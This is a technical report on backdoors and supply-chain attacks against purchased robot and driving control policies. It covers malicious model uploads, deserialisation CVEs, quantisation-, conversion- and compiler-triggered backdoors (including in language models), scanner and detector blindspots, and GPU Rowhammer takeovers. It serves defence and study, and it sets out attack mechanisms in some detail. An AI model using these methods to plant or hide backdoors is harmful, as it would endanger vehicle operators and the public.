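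On 27 March 2026, someone uploaded a file to Hugging Face that posed as the language model Qwen2 and contained a reverse shell, a program that lets an outsider control the computer remotely. A researcher reported it three days later and Hugging Face removed it (*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, 2026). In May, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described an upload that posed as LoRA weights, a small add-on that adjusts a larger model. When Ali loaded its files in a controlled setting, they searched the computer, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the upload as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

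Neither of the 2026 uploads posed as a control policy, but the same trick would work with one because the malicious part of the file does not depend on what the network does. For now, the greatest risk is probably to the engineers who download and test policies, rather than to the vehicles. An engineer's computer may hold the passwords and signing keys for a whole fleet.

### Flaws in robot-policy software

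Even when a model file is harmless, the software that handles it can be open to attack. LeRobot, Hugging Face's software for robot learning, works mainly with policies that imitate human demonstrations and can save them as safetensors files. It also lets a small robot send its observations to a policy on a more powerful computer and receive actions in return. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, both machines unpacked these messages with pickle in all versions up to 0.5.1. The connection was unencrypted and did not verify the sender. Anyone who could reach either machine over the network could therefore run code on it.

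MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. It credits the discovery to Valentin Lobstein and dates the first public disclosure to 27 February 2026, eight weeks before the official entry appeared. A demonstration of the attack is public, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that attackers could automate it. Version 0.6.0 came out in July, but its announcement, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), does not mention the flaw. Users would need to check the code to confirm that upgrading fixes it.

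NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, which trains robot policies in simulation, often by reinforcement learning, had similar problems. One flaw was in the part that reads SB3 settings. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23356* (2025) gives it a severity of 8.4 and lists all versions before 2.2.1 as affected. A second flaw, in how Isaac Lab unpacks saved data, followed two months later. It had a severity of 9.0 and affected versions before 2.3.0, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33210* (2025). A supplier running an old version could therefore lose control of its training computer, including the rewards, the simulator and the finished weights.

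Isaac GR00T, a large robot model that learns mainly from demonstrations, had two such flaws in the same component. The first appeared in Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), dated 20 August 2025. NVIDIA received a report of the second one day later. Zero Day Initiative's *ZDI-25-1041* (2025) rates its severity at 9.8 and warns that an attacker could take full control of the computer without a password. The dates suggest that the first repair was incomplete, but the advisories don't state this. NVIDIA has issued updates for both flaws.

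A flaw outside robotics shows how such an intrusion could lead to a backdoor. OmniGen2-RL uses reinforcement learning to improve an image generator, and a separate server calculates the rewards. According to Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-25873* (2026), that server unpacked incoming requests with pickle, so an outsider could run code on it. An attacker who did so could change the rewards during training, but would also have to get the trigger into the observations to carry out the weaker of TrojDRL's attacks.

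### What file scanners catch and miss

A file scanner inspects a pickle file without loading it. Most scanners check the functions the file imports against a list of permitted or forbidden names. This works well against crude attacks, because legitimate policies seldom need a function that sends commands to the operating system.

Other functions appear in both harmless and malicious files, so their names alone are weak evidence of whether a file is malicious. Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless files, and it wrongly flagged 177 of them (25.1%). The 706 included all 21 files in their survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". A second scanner, Fickling, flagged nearly every file.

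Scanners also miss attacks. A PyTorch file can be an archive with pickle data inside, and a scanner may look for that data in different places than PyTorch does. None of the three scanners tested could examine files built to exploit this difference. Qin and colleagues also found a new way to hide an import. Pickle lets a number stand for a function, and a table in the running program links the two. A malicious file can change the table and then use a harmless-looking number. ModelScan missed every file that did this, while PickleScan flagged them all.

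Their scanner, DITTO, simulates the instructions step by step without executing the dangerous ones, then infers the purpose of each imported function. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and raised false alarms on 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. However, the researchers built the test collection themselves, and some of the malicious files used the attack they had just discovered. An attacker who has studied DITTO may be able to evade it.

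Even a low rate of false alarms creates work. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, a scanner with DITTO's false-alarm rate raises about 70 false alarms for each real one. PickleScan's rate would produce about 2,500, and people who see that many warnings learn to ignore them.

Restricted loaders are stricter and refuse any function outside an approved list. One such loader, PickleBall, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 from the YOLO family of object detectors. This may be acceptable for a simple lane-keeping network, whose weights need few special functions. Formats other than pickle can also be risky. Smith and Ingram note that the Keras library has a safe mode but still loads unsafe code from files made with older versions.

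All these tools look for dangerous instructions, so they miss a backdoor in the weights or a settings file that divides pixel values by 128 instead of 255. A clean scan means that the file is probably safe to open, but it does not show that the policy is safe to drive with.

### Hashes, signatures and build records

Signatures deal with another problem, which is whether the file that arrived is the one the supplier sent. For the lane-keeping policy, the process could run as follows:

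1. The supplier computes a hash of each file, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash.
2. The supplier signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key could have made it.
3. The computer service that trained the policy writes a build record and signs that as well.
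4. The buyer recomputes the hashes, checks both signatures, and confirms that the signer is the expected supplier.

An unsigned hash gives little protection against someone who controls the download page, because that person can replace both the file and the hash. *Sentry* (2025) explains that a signature lets the recipient verify that nobody altered the file in transit.

Keeping a private key secret for years is difficult, so many projects use Sigstore. The publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the file. A public log then records the signature, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). The log shows who signed a file but not which repository distributed it. A stranger who edits a policy and uploads the copy under a similar name can also give it a valid signature, so the buyer has to check the signer's name as well as the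 signature.

The model-signing standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) covers the hashes of all files in a model's folder. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way, but users still have to check them manually on download, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack of the same kind as the altered pixel divisor. It works through unsigned templates and settings around a signed model, and fails if the signature covers the entire package and the user checks it when the model runs.

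Build records usually follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for documenting how software was produced. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), each record contains the file's name, the type of claim and the claim itself, in that order. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that an SLSA claim covers who ran the build, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components that went into it.

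Such a record would help against TrojanentRL, the attack through a tampered training library. If someone later discovers the tampering, buyers can find the affected policies by searching the build records for the library's hash. The record alone would not reveal the tampering, because it only shows which library the supplier used.

A supplier that planted a backdoor can complete all four steps without falsifying anything. The hashes match, the signature is genuine, and the record is accurate, since the supplier did train the policy with its own script on its own computers. The vehicle still turns hard left when the white square comes into view. The steps still give the buyer evidence of responsibility, because after a crash the supplier can hardly argue that someone else altered the file.

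### A signed model and the file people actually run

The signature also stops being useful when someone converts the policy. Liu and Tsai (2026) measured this for language models in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. A developer may sign the original model, but most people with ordinary computers run a smaller, quantised version in GGUF format, often made by a third party. The quantised file has different contents and therefore a different hash, so the developer's signature can't be used to verify it.

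The third party could sign the quantised file, which would prove who made it, but a dishonest converter could also validly sign a file containing a backdoor. To check that the file came from the signed model, a buyer has to repeat the conversion and compare the two results bit by bit. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already makes this kind of check possible for more than 96% of its software packages.

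Liu and Tsai checked 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories for the information needed to verify them. None recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, partly because the GGUF format has no field for it. By their standard, nobody could therefore verify any of these repositories from the published record.

Liu and Tsai were, however, able to reproduce some files exactly. They tried eight from four repositories that disclosed more than most. After working out a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network, they reproduced seven on one type of processor and five on another. Better records would therefore solve much of the problem with little extra work.

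When a carmaker converts a control policy for a vehicle's chip, the file that runs also differs from the file that was signed. The carmaker can keep records of its own conversion, but if it receives an already converted policy, it would need them from the supplier. Even a perfect match between a repeated conversion and the running file would prove only that the conversion was faithful. If the original policy had a backdoor, repeating an honest conversion would reproduce it, so Liu and Tsai exclude malicious original weights from what their method can detect.

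### What the law requires

Three sets of rules affect bought driving software: a United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, a US trade rule and the EU's AI Act. None explicitly requires anyone to test a bought driving policy for backdoors, although the UN regulation comes fairly close.

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a vehicle type. The EU has applied it to new types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not take part in the agreement under which the regulation was issued. A carmaker must identify and manage supplier-related risks for each vehicle type and show how it handles its dependence on suppliers. Because these duties fall on the carmaker, a supplier has to provide only what its contract requires.

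An annex to the regulation lists threats that the carmaker must consider, including hardware or software engineered to enable an attack. A backdoored policy fits that description well. The carmaker must also test whether its protective measures work before the vehicle is approved. But the regulation was written for conventional software and specifies no test for a trained network. An approval authority could ask how the carmaker looked for backdoors, but a carmaker that hadn't looked could probably still gain approval.

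The US Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, published in January 2025, bars carmakers from knowingly selling passenger vehicles in the United States if the software for automated driving or external communication comes from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on communication hardware follows with model year 2030. Carmakers must investigate their supply chains and declare that they comply.

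The rule has gaps that matter for purchased policies. It counts a system as automated driving only if it can handle the entire driving task, so driver assistance that a person must supervise falls outside that part of the ban. It exempts software made before 17 March 2026 unless a Chinese or Russian company later alters it, so a policy would lose the exemption if its Chinese or Russian supplier retrained it after that date. It also largely exempts open-source software, which it defines by access to the source code. It is unclear how this applies to a policy with public weights but secret training data.

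A company's nationality is a crude guide to how its trained policy will behave. The rule would exclude a sound policy from Shanghai but admit a backdoored one from Detroit. It may still reduce the serious risk that a foreign government orders a supplier to misuse its access, including through later updates.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that builds a bought component into a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with the supplier covering the information, technical access and other help the company needs to meet its own obligations. The agreement could give the buyer the right to see training records or run its own tests. This requirement does not cover components released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models, so a lane-keeping policy downloaded for free from a public repository would usually come without this help. A company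 that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the original provider's legal duties.

Article 25 has little direct effect on cars, because the AI Act leaves vehicles that need type approval to vehicle law and exempts them from most of its requirements. When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, it must take account of the Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, which calls for measures against poisoned training data and tampered pretrained components "where appropriate". This could eventually lead to backdoor tests for cars, but the Act doesn't require any now. A robot or small delivery vehicle outside the type-approval system may come under other product laws, and its maker has to check how the Act treats those laws.

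An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, which include most machines a control policy might steer. Until the duties apply, a buyer who wants training records, a signed package or permission to test for backdoors has to negotiate them in the purchase contract.

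## Changes made when the policy is compressed and compiled for its target hardware

A buyer who tests the delivered policy and then converts it for the vehicle's chip deploys a program they haven't tested. Conversion usually rounds the weights, and a compiler then reorganises the calculations to suit the chip. An attacker can prepare a network whose backdoor appears only after one of these steps, or can plant a backdoor during the step itself. Engineers tend to treat both steps as harmless because they normally change the outputs very little.

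The experiments below all tested image classifiers or language models, not control policies. Some of the results apply to driving much better than others.

### How rounding changes a weight

Quantisation replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size s:

ŵ = s · clip( round(w / s), n, p )

Here "round" gives the nearest whole number, and "clip" keeps it between the limits n and p, which are −128 and 127 for 8 bits. The largest weight usually sets the step. If that weight is 1, the step is about 0.008 with 8 bits and 0.14 with 4 bits.

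Rounding weights to the nearest 0.1 turns 0.149 into 0.1 and 0.151 into 0.2, so the difference between them grows fifty-fold, from 0.002 to 0.1. Rounding can also remove a difference, since 0.151 and 0.249 both become 0.2 even though they were 0.098 apart.

In an ordinary network, some rounding errors are positive and others negative, so they mostly cancel out. An attacker can choose the weights so that the errors add up, much as calculated sensor changes can all push a driving policy's command in the same direction.

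### Backdoors that wake up after quantisation

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, attacked two translation models in three stages:

1. They trained the model to mistranslate certain words.
2. They quantised it and noted, for each weight, the range of values that round to the same result. With a step of 0.1, a weight that becomes 0.2 can lie anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25.
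3. They retrained the full-precision model on correct translations. Whenever a weight left its range, they moved it back to the edge.

The resulting model translates properly at full precision, but quantising it reproduces the malicious model from the first stage.

The models translated military messages from English into Ukrainian, and the attack swapped words such as "enemy" and "ally". At full precision, neither model inverted any of these terms. At 8 bits, the two models inverted 56% and 83% of the terms, and at 4 bits, 82% and 85.02%. Overall translation quality also fell, in one model from 22.9 to 17.2 on a 100-point scale. A buyer might notice this but blame the compression. The messages came from templates with a limited vocabulary, which probably made the swap easier to learn than with real messages.

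An attacker can also train for both precisions at once. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, minimise

L = L_full + c₁ L_compressed

L_full penalises the full-precision network for any wrong answer, whether or not the trigger is present. L_compressed penalises the compressed versions for wrong answers on ordinary images and for any answer other than the attacker's on triggered images. The constant c₁ balances the two parts. For the lane-keeping policy, L_full would require the full-precision network to steer normally even with a white square in view, while L_compressed would require the compressed versions to turn hard left when the square appears.

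Evans and Tanner used a white square as the trigger for four image classifiers, repeating earlier experiments by other researchers. This table shows the share of triggered images that each classifier assigned to the attacker's class, averaged over five runs.

| Classifier | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 15% | 92% | 78% |
| MobileNetV2 | 11% | 86% | 89% |
| ResNet18 | 24% | 100% | 100% |
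| VGG16 | 13% | 13% | 90% |

The images fall into ten classes, so a rate near 10% probably means the trigger had little effect. VGG16's backdoor stayed inactive at 8 bits, so a buyer who tested only an 8-bit version would have missed it. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by at most 1.3 percentage points between 32 and 8 bits.

Other kinds of compression can have the same effect. In a ResNet18 prepared for pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, removing 20% of the weights raised attack success from 12% to 96%.

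Evans and Tanner also prove that a small enough change to the weights can't alter a classifier's answer. The answer can change only if

γ ≤ √2 · L_θ · ‖Δθ‖

where γ is the top class's lead over the runner-up, ‖Δθ‖ is the overall size of the weight change, and L_θ measures how strongly the scores respond to such changes. For one test image, the lead was 2.55. Pruning 10% of the weights gave 1.61 on the right-hand side, so the answer was safe, and in practice it changed only at 17%. However, the guarantee covers one image at a time. A buyer would need it for every image the vehicle might see, including those with an unknown trigger.

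### How much the attacker must know about the conversion

An attacker who guesses the wrong quantisation method may achieve little. Dardini and colleagues prepared both translation models for 8-bit quantisation, then converted them with three 4-bit methods. One model's inversion rate fell from 86% to about 6% under all three. The other's fell from 84% to 5% under two methods but only to 46% under the third. Changing the retraining stage raised that 46% to 72%.

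A buyer could therefore weaken some attacks by not telling the supplier which method it will use. This helps little if the supplier also provides the conversion software, as NVIDIA does for its driving models, or if the target chip supports only one common format.

### Backdoors planted by the conversion tool

The supplier's policy can also be clean when it reaches the conversion tool and have a backdoor when it leaves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, describe an attack called QURA that works only through the choice between rounding up and rounding down:

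ŵ = s · clip( ⌊w / s⌋ + R, n, p )

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and R is 0 or 1. A benign tool usually sets R to the value that brings the result closer to w. QURA sometimes uses the other value, so 0.149 might become 0.2 instead of 0.1.

The tampered tool needs a few hundred unlabelled sample images, which buyers often provide anyway so that the tool can measure the network's normal range of values. It first calculates a trigger patch that already pushes the network towards the attacker's answer. Then it works through the layers and finds, for each weight, which rounding direction strengthens the backdoor and which preserves accuracy. It uses the shared direction when the two agree, but when they conflict it favours the backdoor for a small share of weights (3% for 4-bit image classifiers), choosing those that help the attack most for the least loss of accuracy. It rounds the remaining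 weights to reduce that loss.

QURA's attack success rate was 100% on a 100-class VGG-16 classifier quantised to 4 bits, and the classifier's accuracy was only 0.9 percentage points lower than after quantisation without the attack. Across nine combinations of classifier and image dataset, the success rate ranged from 78% to 100%.

With 8 bits, the quantization steps are smaller, so the attacker can change the weights less. On a ResNet-18 classifier with ten classes, the attack succeeded only 35% of the time and still lowered accuracy by about three points. On a harder task, it succeeded 95% of the time but cut accuracy from 53% to 20%, which any buyer would notice. Vision transformers were the exception, with QURA succeeding at least 98% of the time at 8 bits and barely changing accuracy. A small convolutional policy at 8 bits may therefore be harder to attack this way than a transformer-based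 driving model.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues list several possible attackers: an outsider who slips malicious code into an open-source quantisation tool, a company that converts models for others, or an employee with access to the conversion system. An outsider who tampers with a popular tool might reach many buyers without knowing who they are or seeing their policies.

A buyer who has the original weights can compare them with the quantised ones. With a step of 0.1, rounding to the nearest value never moves an unclipped weight by more than 0.05, so a shift from 0.149 to 0.2 would stand out. But some legitimate tools round selected weights away from the nearest value because this can improve accuracy, so the comparison is most useful when the buyer knows the tool was supposed to round to the nearest value. Otherwise, the buyer can repeat the conversion with a trusted copy of the tool.

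### Why detectors can fail on converted networks

In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five backdoor detectors on two image classifiers with ordinary backdoors, which were active at every precision. The detectors found the backdoor in 2 of 10 tests at 32 bits and in none at 8 bits, although the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time there.

Both successes came from the same detector, Neural Cleanse. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every image to that class. An unusually small patch is suspicious because a backdoor may reduce the change needed to reach that class. In one 32-bit classifier, the patch for the attacker's class had a size of 216, compared with a median of 282. At 8 bits, Neural Cleanse reported the same size, 27.9, for every class.

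Pandey and Ye attribute this to the way rounding distorts the network's response to small changes. Ten identical results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the search received no usable gradients to guide its changes to the patch. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that current tools don't directly calculate gradients for quantised networks. The 8-bit conversion also used a PyTorch function that normally leaves convolutional layers unchanged, and the classifier had only one layer of another kind. The conversion therefore probably hardly changed the network, and accuracy stayed the same to a tenth of a percentage point.

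The 4-bit tests support this reading. In those tests, Pandey and Ye rounded the weights but stored them as 32-bit numbers, so gradients were available. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in the traffic-sign classifier but missed the one in the other classifier, whose accuracy had dropped from 91% to 53%, too low to deploy.

Pandey and Ye advise buyers to run detectors before quantisation. This makes sense for ordinary backdoors, but testing only at that stage would miss a backdoor that is dormant until quantisation and anything QURA adds later. A buyer could also run the detector on a copy of the model that stores the quantised weights as 32-bit numbers, so that gradients can still be computed.

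### Removing a dormant backdoor

If a buyer suspects a dormant backdoor, one option is to alter the weights slightly before quantising them. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose a method called QVec, which comes from task arithmetic, the practice of changing a network's behaviour by adding or subtracting differences between sets of weights. QVec quantises the network once, measures how far each weight moved, and shifts the original weights in the opposite direction:

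W′ = W − α( Q(W) − W )

Q(W) stands for the quantised weights, and α sets the size of the correction. The buyer then quantises W′ and deploys the result.

With a step of 0.1 and α = 0.5, a weight of 0.149 rounds to 0.1, a change of −0.049. The correction raises the original weight to 0.1735, which rounds to 0.2. A weight of 0.12 rises only to 0.13 and still rounds to 0.1. The method therefore mainly reverses the rounding of weights near a midpoint between two steps. A dormant backdoor may depend heavily on such weights, since retraining can push them to the edges of their rounding ranges.

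In one 8-bit classifier, QVec cut attack success from 98.24% to 0.14%, while accuracy fell from 90.2% to 88.8%. It also cut the rate at which an 8-bit language model inserted an attacker's keyword into its answers from 93% to 0.07%. The method was less reliable at 4 bits. The trigger still worked in 18.2% of cases for one classifier, and for another, no value of α met the stricter of two accuracy requirements.

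A buyer may also be unable to match these results. When several values of α preserve accuracy, the published procedure picks the one with the lowest attack success, but a buyer can't measure attack success without knowing the trigger. Yang and colleagues also exclude tampered conversion tools such as QURA, because such a tool would also round the corrected weights maliciously.

### Compilers that change the result

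Even without quantisation, compiling a network changes its outputs slightly. Computers round after each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Deep learning compilers reorder and merge operations to make the network faster, for example by replacing "multiply by 0.1, add 0.3, subtract 0.1" with "multiply by 0.1, add 0.2". In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used compilers and found differences of less than a millionth, none of which changed a classifier's decision on 100 random images.

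They then built an attack that uses these differences to switch on a signal inside the compiled network. The attacker calculates a trigger that produces unusually high values in the first part of the network, then sets a threshold between the values it produces before and after compilation. Suppose a triggered image produces 3.4999998 before compilation and 3.5000002 afterwards. With a threshold of 3.5, the signal is off in the original network and on in the compiled one. The attacker trains the remaining layers to give the chosen answer when the signal is on.

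Across six classifiers, the trigger worked 100% of the time after compilation and no better than chance before it. Four detectors flagged none of the original networks. On ordinary images, the original and compiled versions always gave the same predictions. The compilers were official and unmodified, so checking their signatures would not have revealed the attack. The attacker normally prepares the network with the buyer's compiler, but the attack also worked with some other compilers.

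Chen, Peng and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and, in 31 of them, found inputs whose prediction changed after compilation. They searched for inputs where the two highest scores were almost equal, so that a tiny difference could reverse their order. Many models that nobody has tampered with have such inputs, and finding one doesn't give an attacker a trigger that works on any image.

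### Different answers on different GPUs

The same file can also give different results on two GPUs, because each adds numbers in the order that suits its circuits. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran a calculation whose exact answer is 1 and got 0.99999994 on an NVIDIA A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100.

One attack changes a classifier's weights until one chosen image has almost equal scores for two classes. It then tries small edits, such as reordering the weights or changing five of their bits, until two GPUs classify the image differently. A supplier could use this to make a model pass on a buyer's test computer and fail on the production hardware.

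Möller and colleagues tested three classifiers on five NVIDIA GPU configurations. The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time for every pair of configurations except one pair that gave identical results for one classifier. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. None of the configurations used an embedded GPU of the kind found in vehicles and robots.

The attack works only on images chosen in advance, and its success falls as the attacker adds more of them. It reliably survived only disturbances smaller than a thirtieth of one brightness level, on the 255-level pixel scale of a typical image classifier. A camera on a moving vehicle would almost never reproduce the chosen image that closely. A single step of fine-tuning also removed at least 94% of these backdoors.

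### What carries over to a control policy

The quantisation attacks probably carry over best to reinforcement learning policies. Rounding doesn't depend on what a network's output represents, and MobileNetV2, with a few million weights, isn't much larger than the lane-keeping policy. A supplier could train a backdoored policy, quantise it, and then retrain the full-precision version to imitate a clean policy while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to the same quantised value. QURA needs no labels, so sample camera images might be enough to use it against a policy.

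Attacks that rely on two options having almost equal scores are less of a threat to policies with continuous outputs. A difference of a millionth can change which class a classifier picks, but it would change a steering angle by only about a millionth. Policies that choose from a short list of actions, such as "left", "straight" and "right", are more exposed. The compiler attack could also affect a steering angle because its switch amplifies the difference inside the network.

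Attack success rates measured on classifiers may understate the danger in driving, because a trigger beside the road can stay in view for dozens of images. However, all the triggers in these image experiments were digital, and a real camera might not reproduce them well enough for the attack to work.

Quantisation can also cause driving errors without an attacker. Small steering errors change the images the policy receives next, so a policy that was barely stable before quantisation may drift out of its lane afterwards. Measuring accuracy on a fixed set of images would not reveal this drift.

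### Testing the policy that will run

Testing each version of the policy can reveal different problems. Tests on the full-precision file can reveal ordinary backdoors but not dormant ones. Tests on a copy with rounded weights stored as 32-bit numbers can reveal backdoors that quantisation activates or that a tool such as QURA adds. These tests can still miss effects of the compiler or the chip, so the buyer also has to test the compiled policy on the same type of device as in the vehicle. Dardini and colleagues argue that safety checks must include the final deployed configuration.

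For the lane-keeping policy, the buyer could feed the same recorded camera images to the original file and to the device and compare the steering commands. Small differences are normal after quantisation, but an image that produces a difference ten times larger than usual deserves a closer look. For complete drives, the buyer should compare average returns and the number of lane departures. A step-by-step comparison would be misleading because the vehicles see different images as soon as their commands differ.

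These comparisons can't reveal a backdoor if none of the images contains the trigger. In the compiler experiments, the two versions agreed on every ordinary image. The buyer therefore also needs images with possible triggers, which a detector may be able to suggest. Even without a trigger, tests on the device can catch a faulty conversion before it causes an accident. The buyer should repeat these tests after every change of compiler, quantisation method or chip, even if the supplier hasn't changed the weights.

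## Corrupted weights in GPU and shared memory

A policy that has passed every test on its final hardware can still change while it runs. The computer copies the weights from storage into memory, and on a shared machine other people's programs use the same memory chips. One of those programs can sometimes cause a bit flip, which changes a stored 0 to 1 or a 1 to 0, in weights it has no permission to access. The file in storage stays intact, so its hash and signature still match. Reloading the file restores the weights, but the attacker can repeat the attack.

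### How Rowhammer works

Most computers and graphics cards keep their working data in DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and reading any cell activates its whole row. Each activation drains a little charge from neighbouring rows. This normally does no harm because the memory refreshes the charge regularly, at least once every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, a type of DRAM common on graphics cards. But if a program activates the same rows often enough between two refreshes, a nearby cell can lose enough charge to flip its bit. Researchers call this Rowhammer. The program reads only its own memory, so ordinary access controls don't stop it.

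The problem has grown as manufacturers pack memory cells closer together. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites earlier measurements in which the first bit flips took about 139,000 activations in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in the newer DDR4 and as few as 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones. Memory makers have added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers keep finding access patterns that these circuits miss.

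Only a small share of memory cells are weak enough for an attacker to flip their bits, and their positions differ from chip to chip. The attacker has to find weak cells and then steer the victim's data onto them.

### What one flip does to a weight

A 16-bit floating-point number uses one bit for its sign, five for its exponent and ten for its digits. A weight of 0.05 has the exponent bits 01010. If the first of them flips to 1, the exponent rises by 16 and the weight is multiplied by 65,536, to about 3,277. Every weight smaller than 2 has a 0 in that position, and trained networks have few larger weights, so a flip there nearly always makes the weight far larger.

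Stored as an 8-bit integer with a step of about 0.008, the same weight becomes 6 steps.

| Storage format | Bit that flips | New value of the weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | Top exponent bit | About 3,277 |
| 8-bit integer | Sign bit | −0.96 |
| 8-bit integer | Next-highest bit | 0.55 |
| 8-bit integer | Lowest bit | 0.055 |

A single bit flip can move an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, or about 1.01 in this example. Quantisation therefore protects fairly well against random flips, but much less well against an attacker who can choose the bits.

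### From eight flips to control of the computer

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits on a separate graphics card. They produced eight flips in four memory banks of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. According to Hu and colleagues, the search took roughly 30 hours. In five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, a single flip in the top exponent bit cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. Error correction was off, and the attacker's program had to share the card with the victim's model, as can happen when cloud customers take turns on one GPU.

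Three attacks that became public around the start of April 2026 instead targeted the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program may use. A program that corrupts its own page table in the right place can read and change everything in the GPU's memory.

GDDRHammer, an attack by Hu and colleagues, caused an average of 129 bit flips per bank. Nearly all the A6000s among the 25 cards they tested were vulnerable. A second attack, GeForge, also worked on a consumer card, the RTX 3060, causing 1,171 flips, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. Wan points out in *GeForge* that one suitable flip is enough to gain access to the GPU's memory.

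GDDRHammer and GeForge could take over the rest of the computer, but only with the IOMMU off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can access. It is off in default BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took over the computer even with the IOMMU on, by corrupting data that NVIDIA's driver trusts.

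These attacks matter for a control policy because the attacker no longer needs a weak memory cell under a particular weight. With write access to all of the GPU's memory, an attacker could in principle replace any weight, or add a switch like InfrectroRL's to a policy that is already running. In the GPUBreach tests, Lin and colleagues copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory. They also cut the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to 0%, without changing any weights, by altering one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations.

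Another customer could carry out such an attack, but so could an ordinary program without administrator rights. A malicious policy file that runs code on an engineer's workstation could therefore use one to take over the whole machine.

### GPUThor and error correction

NVIDIA's first advice, in July 2025, was to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair errors. On the cards in question, each group of 16 bytes seems to have one extra byte. The hardware can repair one flipped bit per group and detect two, but three flips may register as a single error and cause it to change the wrong bit. ECC was enough to stop the earlier GPU attacks, which produced too few flips for two to land in the same group.

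*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced far more bit flips by activating the important rows more intensively. This table shows the results with ECC off. The last column gives the number of groups, across four memory banks, in which two bits flipped.

| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Groups with two flips |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 |
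| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 |

The paper's headline figure of 500 times more flips than GDDRHammer compares its A5000 result with GDDRHammer's A6000 result. On the A6000, the increase was about 150-fold. The additional flips cut the time needed to take over a computer with ECC off to about a minute on each card.

Lin and colleagues tested GPUThor with ECC enabled only on the A6000. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let them enable ECC. The groups with two flips suggest that ECC would fail on those cards too, but nobody has demonstrated it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly reports that the attack takes over computers with any of the four cards, even with ECC enabled.

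On the A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct, about one an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until a reset. The attack also flipped three bits together once, and the hardware corrected them wrongly without reporting an error.

Both kinds of error could give the attacker full control of the computer. The silent error worked even with the IOMMU on. The detected errors required the IOMMU to be off, and the attacker had to finish before the GPU stopped, which took about 10 milliseconds. Preparation took four days and the final step less than two minutes.

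NVIDIA published guidance on 21 August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among research institutions, it recommends combining ECC, the IOMMU, monitoring of memory errors and stricter control over who shares a GPU. OSG warns that ECC is not a complete solution and that a driver update alone won't fix the problem. The researchers planned to release their exploit code on 15 November, according to The Next Web.

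### Which memory and boards researchers have tested

A vehicle or robot seldom contains an A6000, so the results for other hardware matter more to many buyers.

| Memory | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 and 3060 | Bit flips |
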